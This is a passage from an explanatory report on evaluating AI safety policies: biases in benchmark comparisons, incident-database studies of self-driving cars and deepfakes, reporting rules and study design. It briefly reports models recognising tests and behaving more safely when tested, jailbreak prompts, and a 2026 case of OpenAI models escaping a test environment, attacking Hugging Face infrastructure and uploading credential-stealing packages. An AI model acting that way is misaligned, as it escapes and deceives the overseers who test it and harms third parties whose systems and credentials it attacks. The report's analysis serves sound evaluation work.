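Reviewers' standards may change too. In the winter, the institute gave them a summary of the EU's Code of Practice as context for each company's behaviour. In the summer, it added California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The institute says these are not grading rules, but a reviewer who has just read what a law requires may expect more. A law could then lower the grade of a company that had not changed, and anyone using the Index to evaluate that law would mistake higher expectations for worse behaviour.

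The institute could check for this by asking the current panel to regrade some of the previous edition's evidence, which it published in full. If the panel gave Meta a 1.30 for the winter evidence instead of 1.10, most of the apparent improvement would come from a difference in grading. The institute could also ask the panel for a second set of grades made without the survey answers.

### Choosing questions that the old model failed

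Regression to the mean can affect benchmark prompts as well as companies. Developers naturally want to test a new model on whatever went wrong with the old one, but if the old model failed a prompt once, that failure may have been bad luck.

Suppose two identical models each have a 20% chance of failing any given prompt. A developer runs the old model once on 1,000 prompts and keeps only the 200 it failed. The old model's failure rate on those 200 is 100%, because that is how the developer chose them. The new model fails about 40 of them, so the developer can report that failures fell from 100% to 20%, although the models are the same. Running the old model again on the 200 prompts would reveal the mistake, because it would also fail about 40.

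Real prompts are not all equally difficult. Suppose instead that both models fail 200 of the 1,000 prompts 80% of the time and the other 800 only 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is still 20%. The old model's 200 failures would typically include 160 of the difficult prompts and 40 of the easy ones, and on a second run it would fail 65% of them. The regression formula gives the same answer:

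expected failure rate on a second run = mean + ρ × (1 − mean) = 0.2 + 0.5625 × 0.8 = 0.65

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same model across all 1,000 prompts. The identical new model would also fail 65%, so the false improvement is 35 points instead of 80. It would shrink to 20 points if the developer kept only prompts that the old model had failed all three times.

Rerunning the old model removes this bias but not a related one. Suppose that each model always fails the same 20% of prompts, but that the two models' failures are unrelated. On a test made of the old model's failures, the old model will fail every prompt each time it is run, and the new model will fail about 20%. A test made of the new model's failures would give the opposite result. The two models are equally safe on the full set of prompts, but rerunning them on the selected prompts would not reveal that.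 The evaluator needs prompts chosen without looking at either model's failures, or a test that includes the failures of both.

In 2021, Jason Phang and colleagues found this second bias in language tests whose creators had made them harder by selecting questions that a particular model got wrong. These questions were harder for other models too, but they disproportionately lowered the score of the model used to select them. When the researchers filtered tests themselves with 18 different models, the ranking of the tested models could depend heavily on which model had done the filtering.

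OpenAI built some of the tests it reports for later versions of GPT-5 around cases that its existing models had not handled well. In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, it cautions that the error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. Testing on such cases is a sensible way to find out whether a known problem persists. But if an older model's failures determined which cases went into the test, comparing that model with its successor will tend to favour the successor.

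The bias can also go the other way. If testers spend weeks looking for prompts that defeat the newest model and then try those prompts on its predecessor, the newest model will look worse than it is.

### Reporting the best of several versions

A developer usually trains many versions of a model before releasing one. If it tests them all and publishes only the best result, it is selecting on luck again, this time good luck.

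Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on its own random sample of 300 prompts. The standard error of each result is 1.7 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten results would be about 7.3%, and the best of 27 would be about 6.5%. Suppose last year's model also had a true failure rate of 10%, but the developer tested only one version of it. The developer would then appear to have reduced the failure rate by an average of nearly three points with ten versions, or more than three with 27. A new test of the winning version would average 10%.

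The number 27 comes from a real case, though not one about safety. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Developers could choose which results to make public. The leaderboard, now called Arena, also indirectly affects safety scores because the Future of Life Institute uses it to help choose which companies to grade.

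The versions a developer compares in practice are not identical, so the one with the best score is probably safer than average. But that score is still likely to make it look safer than it is. To avoid this, the developer should use one test to choose a version and a separate test to report how safe it is. It should also disclose how many versions it tried and confirm that the one it tested is the one it released.

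Choosing among benchmarks has the same effect as choosing among versions. Stanford HAI found that developers report results on few of the common safety benchmarks, so a reader can't tell whether a company left one out because it was irrelevant or because the result was bad. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published capability tests when they released their model, but only four published risk tests. Only IBM released enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. An independent organisation can avoid this problem by running the same benchmarks on every company's model.

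### Other differences between two tests

Most leading developers replace their model between two annual measurements. The Transparency Index, for example, scored Meta for Llama 2 and later for Llama 4. This is the right comparison for judging whether a company's current products are safer than last year's. To judge what a policy did, the evaluator also has to consider everything else that changed with the model, including its size and training data. Knowing exactly which version each test used helps, but Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not explain how they number and retire versions. Many people may also keep using the old model. If half of all conversations still go to an old model that fails 10% of the time and half go to a new one that fails 4% of the time, users experience a failure rate of 7%.

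A more capable model may do better on a safety test because it understands the questions better. To measure this, Ren and colleagues combined many models' results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score and correlated it with the models' results on safety tests. Even when the correlation is high, a model that makes fewer mistakes may be safer, even if no policy caused the change. On tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a weapon, greater capability makes a model look worse.

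An evaluator can partly allow for this by estimating how safety scores change with capability among models that the policy did not affect. For example, if each extra point of capability goes with a failure rate half a point lower, and a new model is 12 points more capable than the old one, capability would account for a drop of six points. If the failure rate actually fell by eight points, the other two would be due to the policy and everything else. The estimate will be rough if there are few unaffected models, so it is better to include some safety tests on which capability makes little difference.

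Developers can also train a model on the test, either deliberately or because the questions were somewhere in the training data. None of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. To detect the problem, an evaluator can write new questions of the same type and difficulty and keep them private. Suppose a model's failure rate falls from 10% to 3% on the public test, but only from 10% to 8% on the private one. About two points of the improvement carry over to new questions, and the other five are probably specific to the public test. The developer may be able to read the private questions once someone sends them to its servers, so the evaluator needs to hold some back for later years.

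Another complication is that models can sometimes tell a test from a real conversation. In a 2025 experiment, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could do this much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model behaves more safely when it detects a test, then

measured failure rate = (1 − r) × failure rate in ordinary use + r × failure rate in recognised tests

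where r is the share of test prompts that the model recognises. Suppose that an old and a new model both fail 10% of the time in ordinary use and 2% of the time when they recognise a test. If the old model recognises 20% of the prompts, its measured failure rate is 8.4%. If the new model recognises 60%, its measured rate is 5.2%, even though users are no safer. Making the prompts more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations with users' permission, should reduce the problem. Evaluators can also check whether the improvement appears in a sample of ordinary conversations, but they would usually need the company's help.

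### Running both models on one test

For most of these problems, the best remedy is to run the old and new models on the same test at the same time. Suppose that a developer reports a failure rate of 12% for last year's model on last year's test and 7% for this year's model on this year's test. An evaluator then fills in the two missing combinations:

| Failure rate (invented) | Last year's test | This year's test |
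|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 12% | 8% |
| This year's model | 11% | 7% |

On either test, the new model is only one point better than the old one. The other four points of the reported improvement come from switching to an easier test. In real data, the two columns may show different improvements, for example if one test contains more questions about a problem that the developer has fixed. The evaluator should then report both differences, not just their average.

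The comparison is most reliable on a third test that neither the developer nor the models have seen, and whose questions weren't chosen because either model failed them. The evaluator should use the same settings and the same judge for both models, and repeat the test on several days. This keeps the questions and scoring the same for both models and makes it much less likely that either was trained on the test. The new model may still be better at recognizing that the same prompts are a test. The results also show only whether the new model is safer, not whether a policy made it safer.

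The old model also has to be available. Outsiders can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public, but they lose access to most others when the company retires them. A law or commitment could require developers to keep retired models available to independent testers for a few years, which would probably cost much less than training the models did.

For the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute dropped two indicators based on one-off tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute and the technology company Cisco, because there was no procedure for repeating them on newer models. It replaced them with a set of tests that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, helped run on the latest models. Running the same tests on each company's previous model in the same week would show how much of a change in the results came from the models.

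## What happened when researchers compared AI incidents before and after policy events?

Incident counts record what happens in ordinary use, so they avoid some of the problems with benchmark prompts and expert grades. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Sophia Abraham and seven colleagues used them to study 39 events, including laws, company policies and fatal crashes. The study appears to be the largest published before-and-after comparison of AI incidents. It covers self-driving cars and deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people). Most of the data come from the AI Incident Database, and one of the researchers works for the organisation that runs it. The researchers mainly wanted to adapt disease-surveillance methods to tell whether a type of AI harm is spreading, stable or under control, and the tests of individual events are a smaller part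 of the study.

### Seventeen events for self-driving cars

The database had 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, or about 0.6 a month. More than half of the months had none, and no month had more than four. Abraham and colleagues chose 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three product launches. For each event, they compared the average monthly count in the six months before and after it using a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. With 17 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false finding is 58%, so they corrected for the number of tests, and none of the events then showed a significant change.

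The events may still have had an effect. At 0.6 incidents a month, a six-month window contains about four. If an event had ended all incidents, the count would have fallen from four to zero, and the coin-toss calculation used earlier for small counts would give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. So even a fully effective policy would probably not have produced a statistically significant result, with or without the correction.

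The directions of the changes are not informative either. The researchers had predicted whether each event would raise or lower the number of incidents. Six of the 17 changes went the way they predicted, eight went the other way, and three were close to zero. The researchers suggest that companies react to a fatal crash so quickly that the six months after it include their reaction. Uber, for example, suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in March 2018.

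Overlapping windows are another likely reason. The list treats the fatal Uber crash and the Uber suspension as separate events, but they happened in the same month, so they have the same result, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations. The fall counts as a surprise for the crash and as a success for the suspension. The six months before the crash also overlap almost entirely with the six months after September 2017, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued its second policy on automated vehicles. Incidents in those months were 1.97 standard deviations above the previous half-year. Because this high period came after the policy and before the crash, it made the policy look harmful and the crash look beneficial.

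### A rule adopted just after a spike

Abraham and colleagues also fitted a time-series model to the monthly counts. To forecast the next month, the model takes its forecast for the current month and moves it only 4.6% of the way toward the actual count. The other 95% of the gap does not carry over into the next forecast.

In February 2025, the last month of the data, there were four incidents after an adjustment for late reports. The model forecast 0.8 a month for the following year. Suppose a regulator had responded to the February count with a rule that had no effect. If the forecast was right, a comparison of February with March would have shown an 80% fall. Averaging over six months would have reduced the apparent effect, but if the other five months before the rule had 0.8 incidents each, the "before" average would be 1.33 and the rule would still appear to have prevented 40% of incidents.

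The model is only a rough guide, since its 95% range for each month extends down to −0.9 incidents, an impossible count. But a simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. The monthly counts have a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, so if luck alone produces a variance equal to the mean, ρ is at most 1 − 0.62/0.75, or about 0.17. On average, at least 83% of a bad month's excess should then disappear.

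One published result fits this pattern. NHTSA issued its first policy on automated vehicles in September 2016, four months after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Incidents then fell by 1.17 standard deviations, the largest fall among the seven events with published results. The "before" window included the aftermath of the crash, so some fall was likely even without the policy.

### The Cruise suspension

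On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the person about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still drive with a human safety driver on board, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023), but it paused its operations.

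California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues found that Cruise filed six to eight reports a month before the suspension and almost none after it. In the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the news media, incidents involving self-driving cars rose slightly, by 0.37 standard deviations. The researchers attribute this rise to a burst of media coverage. An evaluator who had only the database might have concluded that the suspension made matters worse.

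Regression to the mean cannot explain the fall in mandatory reports. The October crash was unusually severe, but the monthly number of collisions had not been unusually high. If Cruise normally had seven collisions a month, a month with none would happen by chance about once in 1,100 months.

Like xAI's suspension of Grok's text replies, the suspension of Cruise's cars clearly worked, because it prevented collisions by keeping the cars off the road. But the collision count can't show whether the cars became safer per mile, because they were hardly driving. It also leaves out what happened to people who would have taken a Cruise taxi and had to travel some other way. A regulator who wants to stop harm from one company's product can use the count, but finding out whether a rule makes that product safer requires a rate, and enough continued use to calculate it.

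Mandatory records can be incomplete too. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise partly because the company had not disclosed full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. Leaving out details can make a collision look less serious without changing the number of collisions.

### Media reports and mandatory reports

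The two records also disagreed beyond the Cruise case. Abraham and colleagues compared them month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. (They describe this period as 85 months, but the dates span only 74.) The state received up to 22 collision reports a month, while the database had at most four incidents. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, so one record accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for slow news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, with an assumed delay of two months, and even that was not statistically significant.

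Noise explains some of this weakness. If ρ for the database's monthly counts is at most 0.17, their correlation with even a perfect measure of the same risk would be at most √0.17, or about 0.4. The actual correlation is well below that, probably because the two records cover different things. Companies must report minor bumps that journalists wouldn't write about. The database includes incidents outside California, crashes of Teslas under human supervision, and a case in which the navigation app Waze sent drivers towards a wildfire.

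The trend also depends on which date is used. On average, a report about a self-driving incident appeared 170 days after the incident. The researchers found a declining trend when they counted by report date, but growth of about 44% every 37 months when they counted by incident date. An evaluator who counts by report date could put incidents from before a policy into the period after it.

Media-based databases are still useful. They cover many harms that no law requires anyone to report, and the researchers argue that experts who know an industry can learn a lot from reading individual cases. But self-driving cars in California are one of the few cases where such a database can be compared with mandatory reports, and its monthly totals there were a poor guide to the number of collisions.

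### Incidents per mile

Growth in use can hide a falling incident rate. In a hypothetical example, people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in the year before a law and 20 million in the year after. Incidents rise from 100 to 120. The count is 20% higher, but the rate has fallen by 40%, from 10 incidents per million conversations to 6.

Abraham and colleagues could make this adjustment for self-driving cars because California publishes the number of miles that companies drive in tests. Between December 2020 and November 2024, they counted 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. That adds up to about 1.1 over four years, which is large compared with the average of 1.67. They conclude that the number of incidents reflects growing deployment rather than growing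 risk. This is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

The rate also includes some incidents from outside California, although all the miles were driven in the state. The mileage comes from "disengagement" reports, which record when a human or the car's own software ended automated driving during tests. Companies do not have to file these reports for driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles*. As companies moved from testing to paid rides, the calculation would have missed more of their miles, while their crashes could still enter the database. The true rate was therefore probably lower than 1.67, and it may have fallen faster than the published trend.

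For most AI products, outsiders have to use a substitute for miles driven. For deepfakes, the researchers used the number of stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given to eight popular tools. Each star lost half its weight every 24 months. However, starring a tool is more like bookmarking it than using it, and many people make deepfakes with apps that are not on GitHub.

### Twenty-two events and deepfakes

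The deepfake data cover 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Abraham and colleagues used a regression model to predict each month's number from GitHub stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curved time trend. They then calculated

excess risk = log(actual incidents) − log(predicted incidents)

and expressed it in standard deviations, so that zero is the average of the whole series. They compared this score in the three months before and after 22 events, again with t-tests and a correction for the number of tests. They also grouped events into four "waves" and compared six months before and after each wave.

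These are the averages they printed:

| Event | Before | After | Closer to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas election deepfake law, September 2019 | −0.54 | −1.08 | No |
| Facebook's detection challenge, December 2019 | −1.42 | +0.35 | Yes |
| California deepfake law, January 2020 | −1.08 | +0.01 | Yes |
| TikTok policy, August 2020 | +0.05 | −1.73 | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | −0.41 | +0.03 | Yes |
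| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | −0.43 | −0.14 | Yes |
| Wave 1, early laws and bans, January 2020 | −0.97 | +0.03 | Yes |
| Wave 2, technical standards, January 2022 | −1.29 | −0.17 | Yes |
| Wave 3, international agreements, October 2023 | −0.22 | +0.04 | Yes |
| Wave 4, labels on platforms, March 2024 | −0.13 | −0.29 | No |

Incident levels moved towards the average after four of the six single events and three of the four waves. Only four of the ten changes were statistically significant after correction: the rises after Facebook's challenge and the first two waves, and the fall after TikTok's policy.

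All three significant rises started from very low scores. Facebook's challenge, a competition to build software that detects deepfakes, had the lowest "before" score in the table. If nothing carried over from one three-month window to the next, regression to the mean alone would have raised the score by 1.42. The actual rise was 1.77. The researchers suggest the challenge led people to discover new ways of making deepfakes, but regression to the mean could account for most of the rise.

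People notice the most striking results, and among 22 events these will come from the ones that happen to fall next to a few extreme months. This selection happened after the events; the scarcity of deepfakes was not why Facebook launched the challenge. Across the six single events, the correlation between the "before" score and the change is −0.91. In a large set of events with no effect, it would be about −0.71 if the before and after windows were independent.

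The windows also overlap. The "after" average for the Texas law and the "before" average for the California law are both −1.08, probably because both cover October to December 2019. The low number of incidents in those months made the Texas law look helpful and the California law look harmful. Three events on the list also fell between 30 October and 1 November 2023: a US executive order, a G7 code of conduct and the Bletchley Declaration (an international statement on AI safety). No before-and-after comparison of monthly data could separate their effects.

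It is not entirely clear what zero means in the table. Elsewhere, the researchers report an average score of +0.69 for January 2023 to January 2025, but every average they report for windows within those two years is below +0.05. If the table uses a different scale, on which the series average is somewhat below zero, the small changes of 2023 and 2024 might differ in whether they were movements towards the average or away from it. The large rises from the lows of 2019 and 2021 would still be movements towards the average unless the average was below about −0.47.

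### TikTok's policy

After TikTok updated its deepfake policy in August 2020, the score fell by 1.78, the largest change in the table and the only significant improvement. The score had been almost exactly average beforehand, so regression to the mean does not explain the fall, but there are other reasons to doubt that the policy caused it.

One is the tiny number of incidents. From July 2020 to February 2022, the database had about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, or roughly one per three-month window. At that rate, 41% of windows would contain none at all. If there were two incidents in the three months before the policy and none in the three months after, a test based on the counts would give a p-value of 0.5. The t-test can give a much smaller one, because three months without incidents have nearly identical scores and therefore look like a very precise measurement. (The logarithm of zero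 is also undefined, so such months need a substitute value, and the size of the fall depends on which value the analyst picks.)

The lower score does not reflect fewer incidents over the longer run, either. In the researchers' own analysis, a period of low scores began in July 2020, the month before the policy. The average score fell from −0.05 before July to −0.83 over the next 20 months, but incidents rose slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3 a month. The score fell because this increase was smaller than the model predicted. In a more detailed breakdown, the researchers label the first 15 of these months "COVID-era suppression", a rival explanation for the fall.

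Finally, TikTok is a single platform, whereas the database covers deepfakes everywhere. The researchers report no comparable improvement after any of the six other platform policies on the list of events.

In their appendix, Abraham and colleagues call the results descriptive evidence. They note that the policies were not assigned at random, that other events may fall in the same three months, and that the rises after the first two waves are consistent with an upward trend that had already begun. They also warn that the database under-represents early deepfakes and gives an academic demonstration the same weight as a multimillion-dollar fraud. In the main text, however, they conclude that early action by platforms reduced risk significantly, while broad measures such as the Bletchley Declaration and the EU AI Act had "null or perverse effects". These tests are too weak to show that difference,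 though it makes sense that a platform can remove deepfakes more directly than an international declaration can.

### A forecast in place of a comparison

Another study, *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025), used a projection as the counterfactual. It looked at "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Other researchers had collected more than 1,400 of them from online communities between December 2022 and December 2023. The number of prompts decreased after OpenAI made ChatGPT harder to jailbreak in June 2023. Cebrian and colleagues compared this decrease with a projection in which the number kept rising, and saw the gap as an illustration of what regulation can achieve.

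The fix very likely had some effect, since it targeted exactly these prompts. But the size of the gap depends on assuming that a trend from about half a year would have continued. If interest in jailbreaks was near a peak in June, the projection was too high and the estimated effect too large. The count also covers shared prompts, not successful attacks, so it would fall if people began sharing prompts privately.

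### When a reporting duty raises the count

Many new AI laws require companies to report incidents. Such a duty is an intervention and an instrument change at the same time, because

reported incidents = rate × exposure × share reported

Suppose that the law in the chatbot example also doubles the share of incidents that anyone reports:

| Invented figures | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
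| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million conversations | 10 | 6 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 120 |
| Share reported | 30% | 60% |
| Reported incidents | 30 | 72 |

The number of reports more than doubles, even though each conversation is 40% safer. The jump can be large in practice. In California, companies reported about ten collisions a month to the state, while the AI Incident Database typically had less than one incident a month.

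AI companies in general seem to report a small share of incidents. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from the database. Outsiders such as journalists, users or researchers discovered the problem in 95% of them. Among the incidents they judged to fall under the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, they found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9%. This figure doesn't measure lawbreaking, because the incidents go back to 2020, long before the Act existed, and the researchers relied on an automated keyword search of public accounts. Incidents that companies detected and fixed privately are also missing. But if companies report only 17% of serious incidents, a law that raised the share to half would roughly triple the number of reports without any change in safety.

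Companies still report incidents selectively, as two cases from 2026 show. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. It did not report an incident from May, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes both cases and suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. To count as serious under the Act, an incident must involve harm such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and it is unclear how far this covers cyberattacks by a model.

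The number of incidents recorded for one failure also depends on the definition used. If a faulty update gives dangerous medical advice to a thousand people, a database might list one incident or a thousand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsettled question and notes that some definitions include near misses while others require actual harm. Such differences may help explain why two reports of the OECD's figures disagree. In the data that Cebrian and colleagues used, the monthly total reached 844 in early 2024, about twice the peak of 435 that Stanford HAI later reported. The higher figure includes "hazards", events that could have led to harm. The OECD may also have changed its method or revised its data between the two reports.

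Better detection has a similar effect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that improves its monitors will find problems it used to miss and may appear less safe than a competitor that doesn't look for them. NHTSA similarly warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer whose vehicles automatically send it detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain.

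### When the rules for reporting change

Changing an existing reporting requirement can also lower the count. Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated vehicle to NHTSA. Since then, if another vehicle hits an automated one and nobody is hurt, the company generally has to report the crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000 or the crash is serious in some other way, such as when a vehicle needs towing. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. It expects 48% of reports on automated vehicles to concern less severe crashes, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, so a threshold for these could noticeably reduce the total. An evaluator of any other policy from mid-2025 should compare only crashes that were reportable under both the old and new rules, such as those in which an airbag inflated or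 someone went to hospital.

California's collision series also has a break, because the state updated its rules on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026). Companies must now report collisions in line with NHTSA's revised order (California DMV, 2026). The new rules also require data on miles travelled (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). This should make future rates more reliable, but researchers cannot simply join the new collision counts to those that Abraham and colleagues used.

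A similar change may be coming for the most advanced AI models. Under California's SB 53, three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that someone was hurt or a catastrophe happened, so the Hugging Face attack might not have been reportable. An executive order now asks state agencies to recommend a broader definition that would cover such cases, and LawAI proposes including near misses. If legislators agree, California's incident count will probably rise just after the incident that prompted the reform. If 2026 was an unusually bad year, regression to the mean would push the count down. Together, these two effects could make the count rise, fall or stay the same, regardless of how the reform affected safety.

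## What would a convincing evaluation look like?

Many of the problems described so far are easier to prevent than to correct, but prevention has to start before the policy does. In a hypothetical example, a rule requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to test each new model for answers that help users commit fraud, and to fix serious failures before release. Four of the nine developers are above the threshold.

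### A study plan for nine developers

The evaluator publishes a dated plan before anyone has seen results. The plan names one main outcome, here the percentage of fraud requests on a private test that a model helps with. It also specifies the baseline period, the comparison group and the scale (percentage points, not percent change). This stops the evaluator from trying several outcomes and reporting only the one that looks significant.

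The evaluator also records when and why each developer came under the rule, what it had already promised elsewhere, and whether it had recently had a scandal. Revenue determines which developers are treated in this case, so the evaluator compares the four treated developers with all five others and does not match them on past scores. Developers stay in the group they belonged to when a legislator proposed the rule, even if their revenue later crosses the threshold. This can dilute the estimated effect, but it prevents anyone from moving developers between groups after seeing their results.

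The evaluator starts testing two years before the rule is proposed and runs a round every six months. Legislators rarely give that much notice, so in practice someone would have to test all the leading developers routinely, whether or not a rule was coming. Each round is spread over several days and uses the same judge and fresh prompts from the private pool. The developers keep their old models available so that, when the evaluator tests the new models after the rule takes effect, it can run the same test on the old ones in the same week. If an old model's failure rate differs clearly from its earlier one, the evaluator should use the new round's results for both the old and new models.

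Companies can already do something similar. OpenAI had five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. It graded the replies in 19 safety categories, and it used recent private traffic to check whether old public conversations still reveal the same failures. A policy evaluation would need private prompts as well, because developers can train on public ones.

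Finally, the developers report how many conversations each version of their models handles every month. The evaluator needs these numbers to convert incident counts into rates and to weight older models by how much people still use them.

Suppose the tests give these average failure rates:

| Invented failure rates (%) | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
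| Treated developers | 40 | 35 | 39 | 36 | 22 |
| Comparison developers | 34 | 33 | 30 | 29 | 26 |
| Gap | 6 | 2 | 9 | 7 | −4 |

The gap averaged 6 points before the rule and is −4 afterwards, so the estimated effect is −10 points. The evaluator then runs placebo tests by pretending that the rule began just before the second, third or fourth test and comparing the gap on that test with the average of the earlier gaps. The resulting "effects" are −4, +5 and +1.3 points. All are much smaller in size than the real estimate, which is encouraging, but with only three placebos, the real estimate would be the largest of the four about a quarter of the time by luck alone.

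A placebo outcome is a failure that the rule should not affect, such as reproducing copyrighted text. If the treated developers also improved by 9 points relative to the others on copyright, something broader than the fraud rule probably affected their results. An improvement of only 1 point would make that explanation less likely.

The last step is to report a range as well as a single number. Before the rule, the gap was never more than 4 points from its average. If it could have moved that far from its average without the rule, the effect is between −14 and −6 points. If it could have moved twice as far, the effect is between −18 and −2 points. These ranges are a simple version of the sensitivity bounds described earlier.

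### A placebo test that changed the result

In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for foodborne illness then fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Their finding became a standard argument for disclosure rules, and nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades.

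Jin and Leslie used data from 1995 to 1999. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the series to 1983–2009 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before the original data began. Much of the later fall was the end of that outbreak. The paper then repeated the original analysis as if other Southern Californian counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. The estimated effect of mandatory grades was a fall of about 24% in these counties, compared with 27% in Los Angeles.

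Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They still found a pronounced decline relative to central and northern California, but it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have made restaurants in nearby counties cleaner. Such spillover is possible, but it can't explain why salmonella rates in both Los Angeles and neighbouring Orange County were already falling in 1996 and 1997. It would also be an odd explanation for 1998, when the rate fell by 41% in Orange County, which had no grades, and by 20% in Los Angeles.

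This doesn't prove that grades are useless. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that designs that avoid false positives are too weak to detect even substantial effects. They had hoped to use admissions as the main outcome of a randomised trial in Seattle and the surrounding county, until they calculated that noise would probably hide even a 20% reduction.

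### How large an effect could nine developers reveal?

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. In *Power Calculations*, a set of lecture slides, Jakiela gives the smallest effect that a study can detect with that probability as a multiple of the standard error. Suppose the change in a developer's score from before the rule to after it has a standard deviation of 8 points across developers, apart from any effect of the rule. Then

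standard error = 8 × √(1/4 + 1/5) = 5.37 points

smallest detectable effect = (2.36 + 0.90) × 5.37 = 17.5 points

The 2.36 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level with nine developers, and the 0.90 is the extra margin needed for 80% power. (In large samples the two add up to about 2.8, which would give 15 points.) The treated developers in the example started with an average failure rate of 37.5%, so the rule would have to eliminate nearly half their failures.

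If the rule really reduced failures by 5 points, the study would have only about a 13% chance of a significant result. To be significant, an estimate would have to be at least 12.7 points, more than twice the true effect. Significant estimates from small studies therefore tend to exaggerate the effect.

Better measurement helps up to a point. Of the variance of 64 in developers' changes, suppose half comes from test noise (16 in each score) and half from real changes at individual companies, such as a new model or a new head of safety. If underlying levels were stable before the rule, more testing would have these effects:

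| Testing schedule (invented) | Standard deviation of changes | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| One test before, one after | 8.0 | 17.5 |
| Four tests before, one after | 7.2 | 15.8 |
| Four tests before, four after | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| No test noise at all | 5.7 | 12.4 |

Real changes in developers' metrics would remain even with a perfect test, and adding prompts or earlier rounds cannot remove them. The study plan, with four tests before the rule and one after, gives an estimate of −10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −21 to +1. This is a promising result from a careful study, but it is not statistically significant. The evaluator would need more than 80 developers to detect a 5-point effect with a standard deviation of 8.

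J-PAL recommends simulating power when a sample is too small for the usual assumptions. An evaluator could take developers' past scores, add an imaginary effect to the scores of four developers chosen at random, and count how often the planned analysis detects it. If it rarely does, it is better to know that before spending two years on the study.

### Randomising inspections and audits

A regulator that must cover every large developer may still be able to choose at random which ones to inspect first. Inspectors can't visit them all at once, so some developers have to wait anyway.

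Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

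The US Department of Labor nevertheless rated this evidence as only "moderate" in a review of the study. The researchers did not know which firms were in the lottery but not drawn, so they had to build a comparison group by matching. An AI regulator could easily avoid this weakness by keeping a list of every developer or product in its own lottery.

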